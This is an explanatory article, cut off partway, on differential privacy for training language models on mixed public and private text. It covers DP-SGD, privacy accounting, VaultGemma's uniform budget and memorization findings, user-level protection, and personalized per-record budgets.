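# Different privacy guarantees for different records when training language models on mixed data

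## What differential privacy promises when training data are mixed

A language model's training set might include public web pages, news articles licensed from a publisher, and people's conversations with a chatbot. In one of those conversations, a woman might describe her diagnosis and ask what to tell her employer. A trained model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text. Reproducing the web page does little harm because anyone can already read it, but reproducing the licensed article could hurt the publisher's business, and reproducing the conversation could lead to the woman losing her job.

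Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical way to limit such leaks. It is a property of the training procedure, which must ensure that adding, removing or changing any one piece of the training data barely alters the probability of any outcome. The protection comes from random noise, and DP in its usual form gives the web page, the article and the conversation the same protection. Several groups of researchers think these texts don't all need the same guarantee, and have proposed ways to set the strength of protection by how private a text is or by what its owner wants. Judging those proposals requires a fairly exact understanding of what DP guarantees and of its drawbacks.

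### The definition

Call the training algorithm *M*, and let *D* and *D′* be two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in a single piece. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If ε and δ were both zero, the model could not depend on its training data at all, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

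The number δ is a small amount by which the bound may be exceeded. In their survey *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain it with a worst case in which the algorithm's output has probability δ of revealing any particular record. Across *n* records, the expected number of exposures is δ*n*, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/*n*. The definition permits this abrupt kind of failure, but the Gaussian noise that the standard training algorithm uses does not produce it.

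The definition leaves two things unspecified. One is how neighbouring datasets may differ. Under the add-remove convention, one dataset contains a piece of data that the other lacks. Under the swap convention (called "replace-one" in the literature), a different piece takes its place. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee against swaps is roughly twice as strong at the same ε. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, while swapping −1 for +1 changes it by 2. A guarantee of ε = 4 for swaps is therefore about as strong as one of ε = 2 for add-remove.

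The other is what counts as one piece, called the privacy unit. For text, it could be a sequence, a whole conversation, or everything one user contributed. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely under DP, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To save computation, the researchers packed documents into sequences of that length, so one sequence can hold several short documents and a long document can run across several sequences. A conversation of 3,000 tokens would take up at least three units, and the stated ε would apply to each separately.

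An ε means little unless its unit is also stated. *We Need a Standard* (2025), which proposes a privacy label, drew on the views of DP experts who considered the unit essential to any stated guarantee, along with ε and δ.

### What ε means in numbers

Picture an attacker who has the finished model, knows every other record in the training set, and holds a copy of the woman's conversation. The only open question is whether training used it. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, states what DP guarantees here, leaving δ aside: studying the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most *e*^ε. If the attacker started at even odds, Bayes' rule turns this into a ceiling on the attacker's confidence of

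$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues derive this formula in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022), and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also contains it. The last column shows that the starting odds matter a great deal.

| ε | Largest change in the odds (*e*^ε) | Ceiling from even odds | Ceiling from a 1-in-1,000 suspicion |
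|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

An attacker learns little at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 8 the guarantee allows the attacker to become nearly certain. This is a concern because Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners usually accept values of ε up to about 10 in deep learning, though they tend to stay below 1 for simple database queries.

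These are upper limits, though, and an actual attacker may fall far short of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues analysed the noise in private training directly, without first reducing it to an ε. In one setting with ε = 4, this lowered the limit on how often an attacker can guess correctly from about 98%, under the usual conversion, to about 68%. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the 2020 US Census, whose published ε of 19.61 appears to offer no protection. The ε that, with no δ, would put the same limit on an attacker's hit rate is about 4.25 at a 1% false-alarm rate and 2.94 at 5%. The published ε is so high largely because it reduces a whole curve of guarantees to a single ε paired with a tiny δ.

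Two records with privacy budgets of 2 and 8 have different guarantees, but the difference in their actual risk depends on the noise used to achieve those budgets. The budgets can be compared fairly only when they use the same δ, the same unit of privacy and the same definition of neighbouring datasets.

### One step of private training

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes it. DP-SGD does four things in each step.

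1. Sampling. Each record enters the step independently with probability *q*, the sampling rate. Most records sit out most steps.
2. Clipping. For each sampled record the algorithm computes a gradient *g*, the direction in which that record would push the model's parameters. If the gradient is longer than a fixed clipping norm *C*, the algorithm shrinks it to length *C*. Shorter gradients pass unchanged.
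3. Noise. The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Update. It divides the noisy sum by the expected number of records in a step and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss.

Clipping is needed because nothing else limits the length of a gradient. Without it, one very unusual record could change the model so much that no reasonable amount of noise would hide its effect.

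*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) compares a training step with a given record in the dataset to the same step without it. If that record is the woman's conversation, sampling skips the conversation with probability 1 − *q*, and the two steps are identical. With probability *q*, sampling includes it, and the noisy sum shifts by the conversation's clipped gradient, which is at most *C* long, while the noise has size σ*C*. An attacker has to detect that shift without knowing in which steps it occurred.

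Prompting the model a million times or inspecting its parameters cannot weaken the guarantee, because DP survives any processing of the trained model that does not use the training data again. However, the guarantee covers only data that went through the noisy training steps. Sinha and colleagues warn that if a developer pretrains a model without DP and then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset) with DP, the pretraining data remain unprotected.

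### Why the noise costs accuracy

Private training adds noise to the gradient of every parameter, and the noise has to be large enough to hide one record. VaultGemma, for example, used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per step. With a billion parameters, its noise vector was about 0.614 × √10⁹ ≈ 19,400 clipping norms long. The clipped gradients in a step can add up to at most 518,000 clipping norms, and in practice add up to much less because they point in different directions. With only 5,000 sequences per step, the noise would have been longer than the sum of the gradients could possibly be. Private training therefore needs very large batches and a lot of computing power to process them.

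Even so, VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, scored 39.8. Some of that gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from private training. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how DP affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly did not exist when GPT-J's pretraining data were collected. Then they had it write articles on those topics and measured the share of its claims that the original articles supported. The share was 37.7% without DP, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Only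 the drop at ε = 8 was statistically significant from the non-DP result. Before any fine-tuning, the share was 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 seems to have taught the model almost nothing about these topics. The private models made up claims about what they had not learned instead of leaving it out.

Differential privacy (DP) is supposed to keep a fact that appears in only one record out of the model. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model picked it up. But a Wikipedia article about DALL-E doesn't need this protection, and a uniform privacy budget limits what the model can learn from it as strictly as what it can learn from a private conversation in the same training set.

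### How losses add up over training

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one leaks a little information about the training data. The simplest way to bound the total leakage is to add up the ε's and the δ's of all the steps. This bound is valid but very loose, because it uses the worst case for every step.

Rényi DP, which Mironov introduced, keeps better books. It measures how far apart the outcomes on two neighbouring datasets are by their Rényi divergence. Writing *P* and *Q* for the two probability distributions of outcomes, the divergence at order α > 1 is

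$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{\ln \sum_{x} P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}.$$

The sum runs over every possible outcome *x*, and becomes an integral when outcomes vary continuously. A higher α puts more weight on rare outcomes that would give a record away. If the divergence never exceeds ρ for any pair of neighbours, the algorithm has a Rényi loss of ρ at order α. Three facts make this useful:

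- The losses of successive steps simply add, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones.
- A step with Gaussian noise and no sampling costs α/(2σ²).
- At the end, a total loss of ρ converts to a budget of ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), for whatever δ one chooses, and one may pick the α that gives the smallest ε.

*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of this conversion and of two later ones.

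For example, suppose training runs for 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 20, every record in every step, and δ = 10⁻⁵. One step alone has ε ≈ 0.24, so adding up 100 steps gives ε ≈ 24, and δ grows to 10⁻³. Under Rényi DP, the total loss is 100 × α/800 = α/8, and the best choice of α (about 10.6) gives ε ≈ 2.5 with δ still at 10⁻⁵. Here ε has grown with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues had already used a forerunner of this method to compute ε ≈ 1.26 for 10,000 steps at a 1% sampling rate, where the best general rule available gave 9.34.

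Sampling reduces the privacy loss further. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) bounds the loss over *T* steps by 2*Tq*²α/σ², where *q* is the sampling rate and σ is the noise multiplier. The bound holds when the sampling rate is small and the noise is large enough. Doubling a record's sampling rate quadruples this bound, and so does halving the noise multiplier. Methods that give records different privacy budgets work largely by adjusting these two numbers.

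### Copies and heavy contributors

The guarantee for one unit weakens when the same information appears in several units. Under group privacy, if training is (ε, δ)-DP for one record, it is (*k*ε, *ke*^{*k*ε}δ)-DP for *k* records together. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a user who contributes 20 records under a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per record. For the user as a whole, the guarantee becomes ε = 40 and δ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is too weak to rule out any privacy loss that people would worry about.

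In real collections, the number of records per person can vary widely. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted the emails per sender in the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's mail. The median sender had 2 and the busiest had 5,049. If every email has the same privacy budget, those two people get very different protection, even though the same policy applies to both. Chatbot users presumably vary in a similar way. One remedy is to make the user the unit of privacy. The algorithm then samples users, averages the gradients of each user's records, and clips that average, so a user with 5,000 emails has the same maximum influence on each update as a user with two.

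Duplicates also weaken the guarantee, though less noticeably. VaultGemma's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. By the general rule, a document that appeared seven times, each time within a single sequence, would have ε = 14 instead of 2. Tighter rules exist for DP-SGD, so the true figure should be lower, but repetition still weakens the guarantee. Facts can also be repeated across records. If the woman's diagnosis also comes up in her sister's conversations and in a colleague's emails, a guarantee for her own conversation does not cover those.

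### What attackers try to do

Memorization means that a model has stored training text in a recoverable form. Extraction means recovering that text by querying the model or inspecting its parameters. Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by giving models the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether they produced the next 50. They detected memorization in every non-private Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. The test counts only exact or nearly exact continuations, so it would miss a model that revealed a patient's diagnosis by paraphrasing the training text.

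In membership inference, the attacker has a more modest aim, which is to find out whether a record they already have was used in training. Learning this can itself be damaging if, for example, the training set comes from an HIV clinic. Membership inference is also a useful test because, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out, where it fails, attacks that reveal more will fail too. In the best-known version, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group handles the record more like the target model does.

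### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" regularly causes confusion because it has a technical meaning and an ordinary one. In DP theory, the sensitivity of a computation is the most that its result can change when one record changes. A count of records has a sensitivity of 1, while the sensitivity of a sum of neural network gradients has no known limit until clipping sets it to *C*. In ordinary speech, a sensitive text is one whose disclosure would hurt somebody.

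How much a record affects the model can be unrelated to how sensitive its content is. A conversation about a diagnosis, in plain and predictable English, may produce a short gradient and barely change the model. A public page of garbled product codes may produce a gradient that reaches the clipping norm every time. Yu and colleagues found that a record's actual privacy loss tracked how badly the model fitted it, and a badly fitted record is not necessarily a private one. DP-SGD has no way to identify the conversation as more sensitive than the product codes. A person or a program has to supply that information by attaching a sensitivity label, which is a mark or score, to a record or a passage.

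### Five policies for a mixed training set

A developer with web pages, licensed articles and private conversations in one training set has five broad options:

- Give every record the same budget, which then has to suit whoever wants the most protection.
- Assign each record its own budget before training (personalized DP), so that the conversation might get ε = 1 and the web page ε = 8.
- Train with one set of clipping and noise settings, and measure how much privacy each record lost in that particular run (individual accounting).
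- Protect only the marked parts of a text, such as the name and the diagnosis, and let the model learn from the rest without noise (selective DP).
- Leave the most sensitive records out of training altogether.

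## The case for one budget for every record

The main attraction of giving every record the same budget is that nobody has to decide which records are sensitive, although it seems crude to treat a web page and a conversation about a diagnosis alike. Sensitivity isn't always obvious from the text. "I'm staying at my sister's from Friday" is small talk to most readers but useful information to a violent ex-husband. A developer with billions of records can't have people read them all, so a program would have to make these judgments. Some of its mistakes would leave people with less protection than they needed, and a single budget prevents anyone from losing protection that way.

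A uniform guarantee also covers kinds of secrets that nobody thought to list. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, consider an attacker who wants a secret from one training record and who has probability κ of guessing it without the model. If training is (ε, δ)-DP for that record, then an attacker who may prompt the model as often as they like ends up with the secret with probability at most

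$$\delta + e^{\varepsilon}\kappa .$$

At ε = 2, the model can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret by up to about 7.4. An attacker who starts with a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing seven random digits of a phone number is still almost certain to fail. But if the attacker could already guess a diagnosis one time in ten, that chance could rise to as much as 74%. The same budget therefore protects some secrets much better than others, although the formula applies to both without anyone having to label them.

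One budget is also easy to explain. A developer can publish an ε, a δ and a privacy unit, and everyone whose data went into training knows which guarantee they have. With several budgets, people would need to know which one applied to them, and that information could be sensitive. If conversations about illness had ε = 1 and everything else had ε = 8, anyone who learned a conversation's budget would learn whether it was about illness.

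Auditing is also simpler with one budget, though outsiders can rarely do it. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard audit, in which the auditor includes a random subset of test records in training and then uses membership inference to guess which ones were included. If the guesses are right more often than the stated ε allows, the guarantee is false. It may be false even if they aren't, because a better attack might have succeeded. With one budget, all the test records help check the same ε, whereas each of several budgets would need its own test records.

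Usually only the developer can insert test records, so Cebere and colleagues propose comparing texts known to be in the training set with texts known not to be. These two groups often differ in other ways too. If the first consists of books from before 2020 and the second of books from after 2023, a program can tell them apart by their vocabulary without using the model. The method estimates how well the groups can be told apart from the texts alone and corrects for this. It has been tried on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, so for now the public mostly has to trust that a developer's private training ran as described.

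### VaultGemma as a test of the policy

VaultGemma was trained with one budget, ε ≤ 2 per 1,024-token sequence, for its entire training set. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first billion-parameter language model trained from scratch this way. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026), Sinha, one of VaultGemma's developers, still used it to show that DP works at production scale. No larger language model trained from scratch with DP appears to have come out by December 2026.

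Google trained VaultGemma on the same data as its non-private model Gemma 2 27B, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. According to *VaultGemma*, training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip handled four sequences at a time, and the system accumulated 64 rounds of gradients before every update, so each step could process up to 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the average step drew. Keeping the sequences short let the developers use larger batches.

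Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore close to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of sequences. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/*n*, so this value is less strict than it looks.

In addition to the uniform budget, Google used automated filters to remove certain personal information and other sensitive data before training, according to its model card, *vaultgemma 1b*. So a program still had to identify what was sensitive. But a mistake by the filter did less harm, because a record it missed still had a budget of 2.

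The developers compare the result with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | Social common sense | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
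| ARC-Easy | School science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores higher than GPT-2 on three of the six tests run on both models and lower on the other three. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, it does little better than guessing. It trails Gemma 3 on every test, by 3 points on SocialIQA and up to 29 on TriviaQA.

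### Why private models are small and their batches large

Google used scaling laws to help choose VaultGemma's size and length of training. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many small training runs to predict how well a larger run will go. Those made for non-private training lead to poor choices under DP, so McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out replacements in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They used BERT models, an older kind of language model that fills in masked words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters, and trained each at 18 levels of noise and also without noise.

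They found it best to describe the noise by the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the number of records in a batch. It measures how much noise remains after the algorithm averages the gradients. For VaultGemma it is 0.614/518,000, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ clipping norms per parameter.

A larger batch lowers this ratio, but only up to a point. If a developer doubles the batch size and keeps the same noise multiplier, the ratio halves. However, each record now enters training twice as often, so keeping the same ε takes more noise. When the sampling rate is tiny, a small increase is enough, and the larger batch is well worth using. At higher rates, the bound on privacy loss that Boenisch and colleagues use becomes a good guide. It depends on *q*²/σ², so doubling the sampling rate *q* requires doubling the noise multiplier σ, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

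McKenna and colleagues also found that raising the privacy budget ε alone brings diminishing returns, while raising ε and the batch size together keeps reducing the noise-batch ratio at a steady pace. This suggests that methods such as IDP-SGD, which give less sensitive records a larger budget, may help little unless the developer also uses larger batches. However, the experiments varied a single budget for all records, so they don't show how much such methods gain.

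For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, whereas the optimum under non-private scaling laws is about 10 billion. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. Without DP, the loss shows no such plateau even at very large scales.

Even with a budget of ε = 1,000, which provides practically no formal protection, the best number of training tokens per parameter followed a pattern closer to the one at ε = 1 than to the non-private one. A developer can therefore give up nearly all of the formal protection and still face much of the drawback of private training.

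McKenna and colleagues estimated that a billion-parameter model would need data from about a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma had a stricter privacy budget and more sequences to draw on. Its 100,000 training steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ operations by the standard approximation. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 20 for non-private training. The VaultGemma team refined the method by estimating the best learning rate for each configuration from seven runs, and predicted the final loss to within 1%. Uniform DP at this scale takes a lot of computation, but a developer can estimate beforehand how much it will need and what loss the model will reach.

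### A model with no detectable memorization that recites its training data

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and found no memorization, which puts the memorization rate for passages sampled that way below roughly 3 in a million. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on differential privacy, Diwan, Wang and Alabi suspected that the sample was mostly passages that occur only once, which language models rarely memorize anyway.

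They chose harder material, starting from a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same text there. The benchmark leaves out continuations that only repeat themselves and those that another model could not be made to produce. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. The attack then worked like Google's test, with 50 tokens to complete.

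| Model | Exact match | Within 10% of the tokens | Exact match, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages exactly. The paper's abstract gives the approximate rate as 12.6%. VaultGemma's exact rate was about 30% lower than that of Gemma 2 2B, which used the same training recipe without DP. Since Gemma 2 2B is twice as large, and larger models memorize more, DP probably accounts for only part of the difference. When Diwan and colleagues asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% exactly.

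Passages can count as memorized even if they aren't private. In one example, VaultGemma completed a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string that identifies a file. Nobody could guess the second half of the hash, so the model must have stored it. But websites copy such strings from one another, and no one is harmed when a model repeats one.

Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal information, using 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is". For two of them (1%), a web search confirmed that the details the model produced belonged to a real person. One completion named an employee of an English council and gave the correct employer and website. The researchers say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization, because they couldn't check whether the details were in the training set. A staff member's contact details may well appear on several public pages.

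Both sets of findings are compatible with VaultGemma's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. When Google released the model, it explained that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

To see how quickly the guarantee weakens, compare a training set that has ten copies of a passage with one that has none. Removing one copy changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus δ. Removing a second copy multiplies what is left by another *e*^ε, including the first δ, and adds a new δ. After *k* copies, the budget is *k*ε and the allowance is

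$$\delta_k=\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right).$$

For ten copies at ε = 2, the budget is 20 and δ is about 0.008. A common shortcut replaces every term in the sum with the largest one and gives a δ of about 0.07. (The looser rule that Ponomareva and colleagues use gives 0.53.) Whichever figure one prefers, the guarantee has stopped meaning much. Putting these values into the formula from Che and colleagues limits an attacker who wants a random seven-digit number:

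| Copies | ε | δ | Ceiling on extracting the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00007% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | no useful limit |

At 13 copies, δ passes 1 and the general rule no longer guarantees anything, even for a secret as long as a hash. Tighter calculations for DP-SGD would give lower numbers, and a weak guarantee doesn't mean an attack will work. Still, five copies in the Pile is only a minimum, and a popular snippet of code could appear in Google's corpus thousands of times.

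It remains hard to explain why Google's test found no memorization in VaultGemma. The same test detected memorization in every non-private Gemma model, so its sample must have contained some text that models memorize. If VaultGemma memorizes repeated passages about 70% as often as Gemma 2 2B, one might expect at least a few hits in a million. Perhaps the sample contained very little text that was repeated often enough to be memorized despite the noise. Outsiders can't check, because Google hasn't released the training data.

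Removing duplicates before training would help, and it requires no judgment about what is sensitive. VaultGemma's developers did nearly the opposite by repeating documents from their better sources. But deduplication finds only copied text, so it would miss a secret that several people describe in their own words.

### Protecting the user instead of the sequence

When one person wrote all the copies, the developer can keep a single budget and make the user the privacy unit. Google recommends this in its announcement wherever it is clear which data belong to which user. This is usually clear for a chatbot's logs but not for most web pages. Even then, the guarantee would not cover what other people write about a user.

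Chua and colleagues compared two ways to protect all of a user's records together. One is to keep at most *k* records from each user and add enough noise to hide *k* records at once. The other is the method described earlier, in which DP-SGD samples users and clips each user's average gradient. They fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the Enron emails and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is split between at each point, so lower is better.

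Without DP, and with up to ten emails per sender, the perplexity was 19.5. At ε = 1 for each sender, it rose to about 34 with either method. At ε = 8, the cap on records gave a lower perplexity than the other method, 28.2 against 29.9, provided the researchers kept each sender's longest emails. Perplexity rose much less on book summaries, from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1 for each book.

These figures compare user-level DP with no DP. User-level DP reduces performance more than protecting single emails does, for two reasons. A cap of ten emails per sender discards nearly everything the busiest senders wrote. And when the algorithm samples users instead of emails, it hides each user in a much smaller group, because the 240,000 training emails came from only about 18,000 senders. In the scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues, the size of the dataset is also the number of people in it. By their estimate,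 a billion-parameter model with user-level protection would need a billion contributors, and few companies have that many users.

The performance lost to privacy depends partly on the training method. *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) summarizes a comparison by Charles and colleagues, who found that, for a fixed amount of computing power, sampling whole users tends to work better than sampling single examples, especially when the guarantee has to be strict. Better pretraining on public text also helps. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose a mixture of public pretraining data that suits the private data. On the Enron emails, with user-level ε = 1, this lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with an equal mixture. Such training remains demanding: even with a model of only 355 million parameters, the researchers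 ran short of memory and privately fine-tuned just its last two layers and output head.

### The cost in facts

Measuring only perplexity can miss a loss of factual accuracy from private training. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles about science as well as on the ones about AI. The model trained at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private model on many of the science topics, but it got fewer facts right. The original articles supported 53.6% of its claims, compared with 56.1% for the non-private model and 52.1% before fine-tuning.

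A language model checked the facts in that experiment, and it often disagreed with human raters about whether an article supported a claim. So Ramesh and colleagues asked five computer science students to judge claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles where both models did well, the students found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% for the model trained at ε = 16. Among the weaker articles, the figures were 19% and 9%. These gaps are wider than the automatic scores suggested, though the sample is small.

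They also had VaultGemma and several non-private models write articles from Wikipedia titles. Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that the original article supported.

| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
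| Science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did about as well on science as GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2 came out before any of them existed. Gemma 2 2B's larger size must explain some of its lead over VaultGemma, but Gemma 3 1B doesn't have that size advantage and scored almost the same as Gemma 2 2B on science.

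The reason seems to be that noise spreads the model's predictions over more words. At each point in a text, the privately fine-tuned models needed more candidate words to cover 90% of the probability, and some of the added words were wrong. DP fine-tuning caused trouble with new facts but did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned before.

The researchers tested how often a fact must occur to be learned by training a small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 epochs (passes through the data). Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that occurred once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 occurrences per epoch, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none, even at that frequency.

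These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which reproduced repeated text at ε = 2. Its batches were so large that the noise in each averaged gradient was tiny, which made the model much more likely to learn a repeated passage. But in both cases, what a uniformly private model learns depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training data, so VaultGemma could complete a widely copied hash and still have learned little about a scientific topic that few pages cover.

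## Giving each record its own budget before training

A uniform budget must satisfy the strictest person in the training set. If one user in a thousand insists on ε = 1 and the rest would accept ε = 8, a developer who wants to keep everybody's data has to train at ε = 1. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is wasteful, since much of the noise then hides data that need little protection. Personalized DP, also called heterogeneous or individual DP, lets the developer give each record its own budget before training.

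### The definition

Write ε<sub>*x*</sub> for the budget of record *x*. A training algorithm *M* satisfies personalized DP if, for every record *x*, every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in *x*, and every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_x}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

This definition adds a subscript to the ε of ordinary DP because ε now depends on which record the two neighbouring datasets differ in. Ordinary DP uses the same ε whichever record that is.

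Boenisch and colleagues prove that an algorithm that gives everyone the smallest budget also satisfies the personalized guarantee, and that an algorithm with personalized budgets satisfies ordinary DP at the largest of them. So if conversations have ε = 1 and web pages have ε = 8, the developer can only state ε = 8 for the training set as a whole.

When a fact appears in several records, the records' budgets add up, whether or not they are equal. If the woman's conversation has a budget of 1 and her sister's public page about the same diagnosis has a budget of 8, removing both can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to *e*⁹, ignoring δ.

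### Stretching and sampling

Two groups developed the idea independently around 2015. Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec (2015) designed the method in *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* for recommendation services, where a user's profile might be a list of bookmarked web pages. Each item in the profile gets a weight between 0 and 1, and its budget is ε times that weight. An item with a weight of 0 has no effect on the result.

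The stretching mechanism shrinks each item's value according to its weight, computes the result, and adds the usual noise. In a sum of values between 0 and 1, an item with a weight of 0.5 enters at half its value, so changing it moves the sum by at most 0.5. Noise that hides a change of 1 at a budget of ε also hides a change of 0.5 at a budget of ε/2. But shrinking the values distorts the sum.

Alaggan and colleagues tested this on a service that matches users with similar interests. They divided about 500 users into three groups. In one setting, the group sizes came from a 2004 poll on attitudes to privacy: 34% very concerned, 43% somewhat concerned and 23% unconcerned. They measured the fraction of a user's held-out items that appeared in the profiles of that user's closest matches. Most of the loss in match quality fell on the very concerned group, which always had the worst results. When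 its share of the users rose from 20% to 80%, the rate for the less concerned groups fell only from 0.22 to 0.19.

Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015), in *Conservative or Liberal?*, point out that stretching doesn't work for every computation. If the task is to count the values that aren't zero, for example, shrinking a value makes no difference to the count. Their sampling mechanism works with any DP algorithm. The developer picks a threshold *t*. Every record with a budget of at least *t* stays in the dataset, and a record with a smaller budget stays with probability

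$$\pi_x=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_x}-1}{e^{t}-1}.$$

The developer then runs an ordinary algorithm with a budget of *t* on the remaining records. A record with a small budget drops out with probability 1 − π<sub>*x*</sub> and cannot affect the outcome, or stays in with probability π<sub>*x*</sub> and can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to *e<sup>t</sup>*. The overall factor is therefore at most 1 − π<sub>*x*</sub> + π<sub>*x*</sub>*e<sup>t</sup>*, which equals *e*<sup>ε<sub>*x*</sub></sup>.

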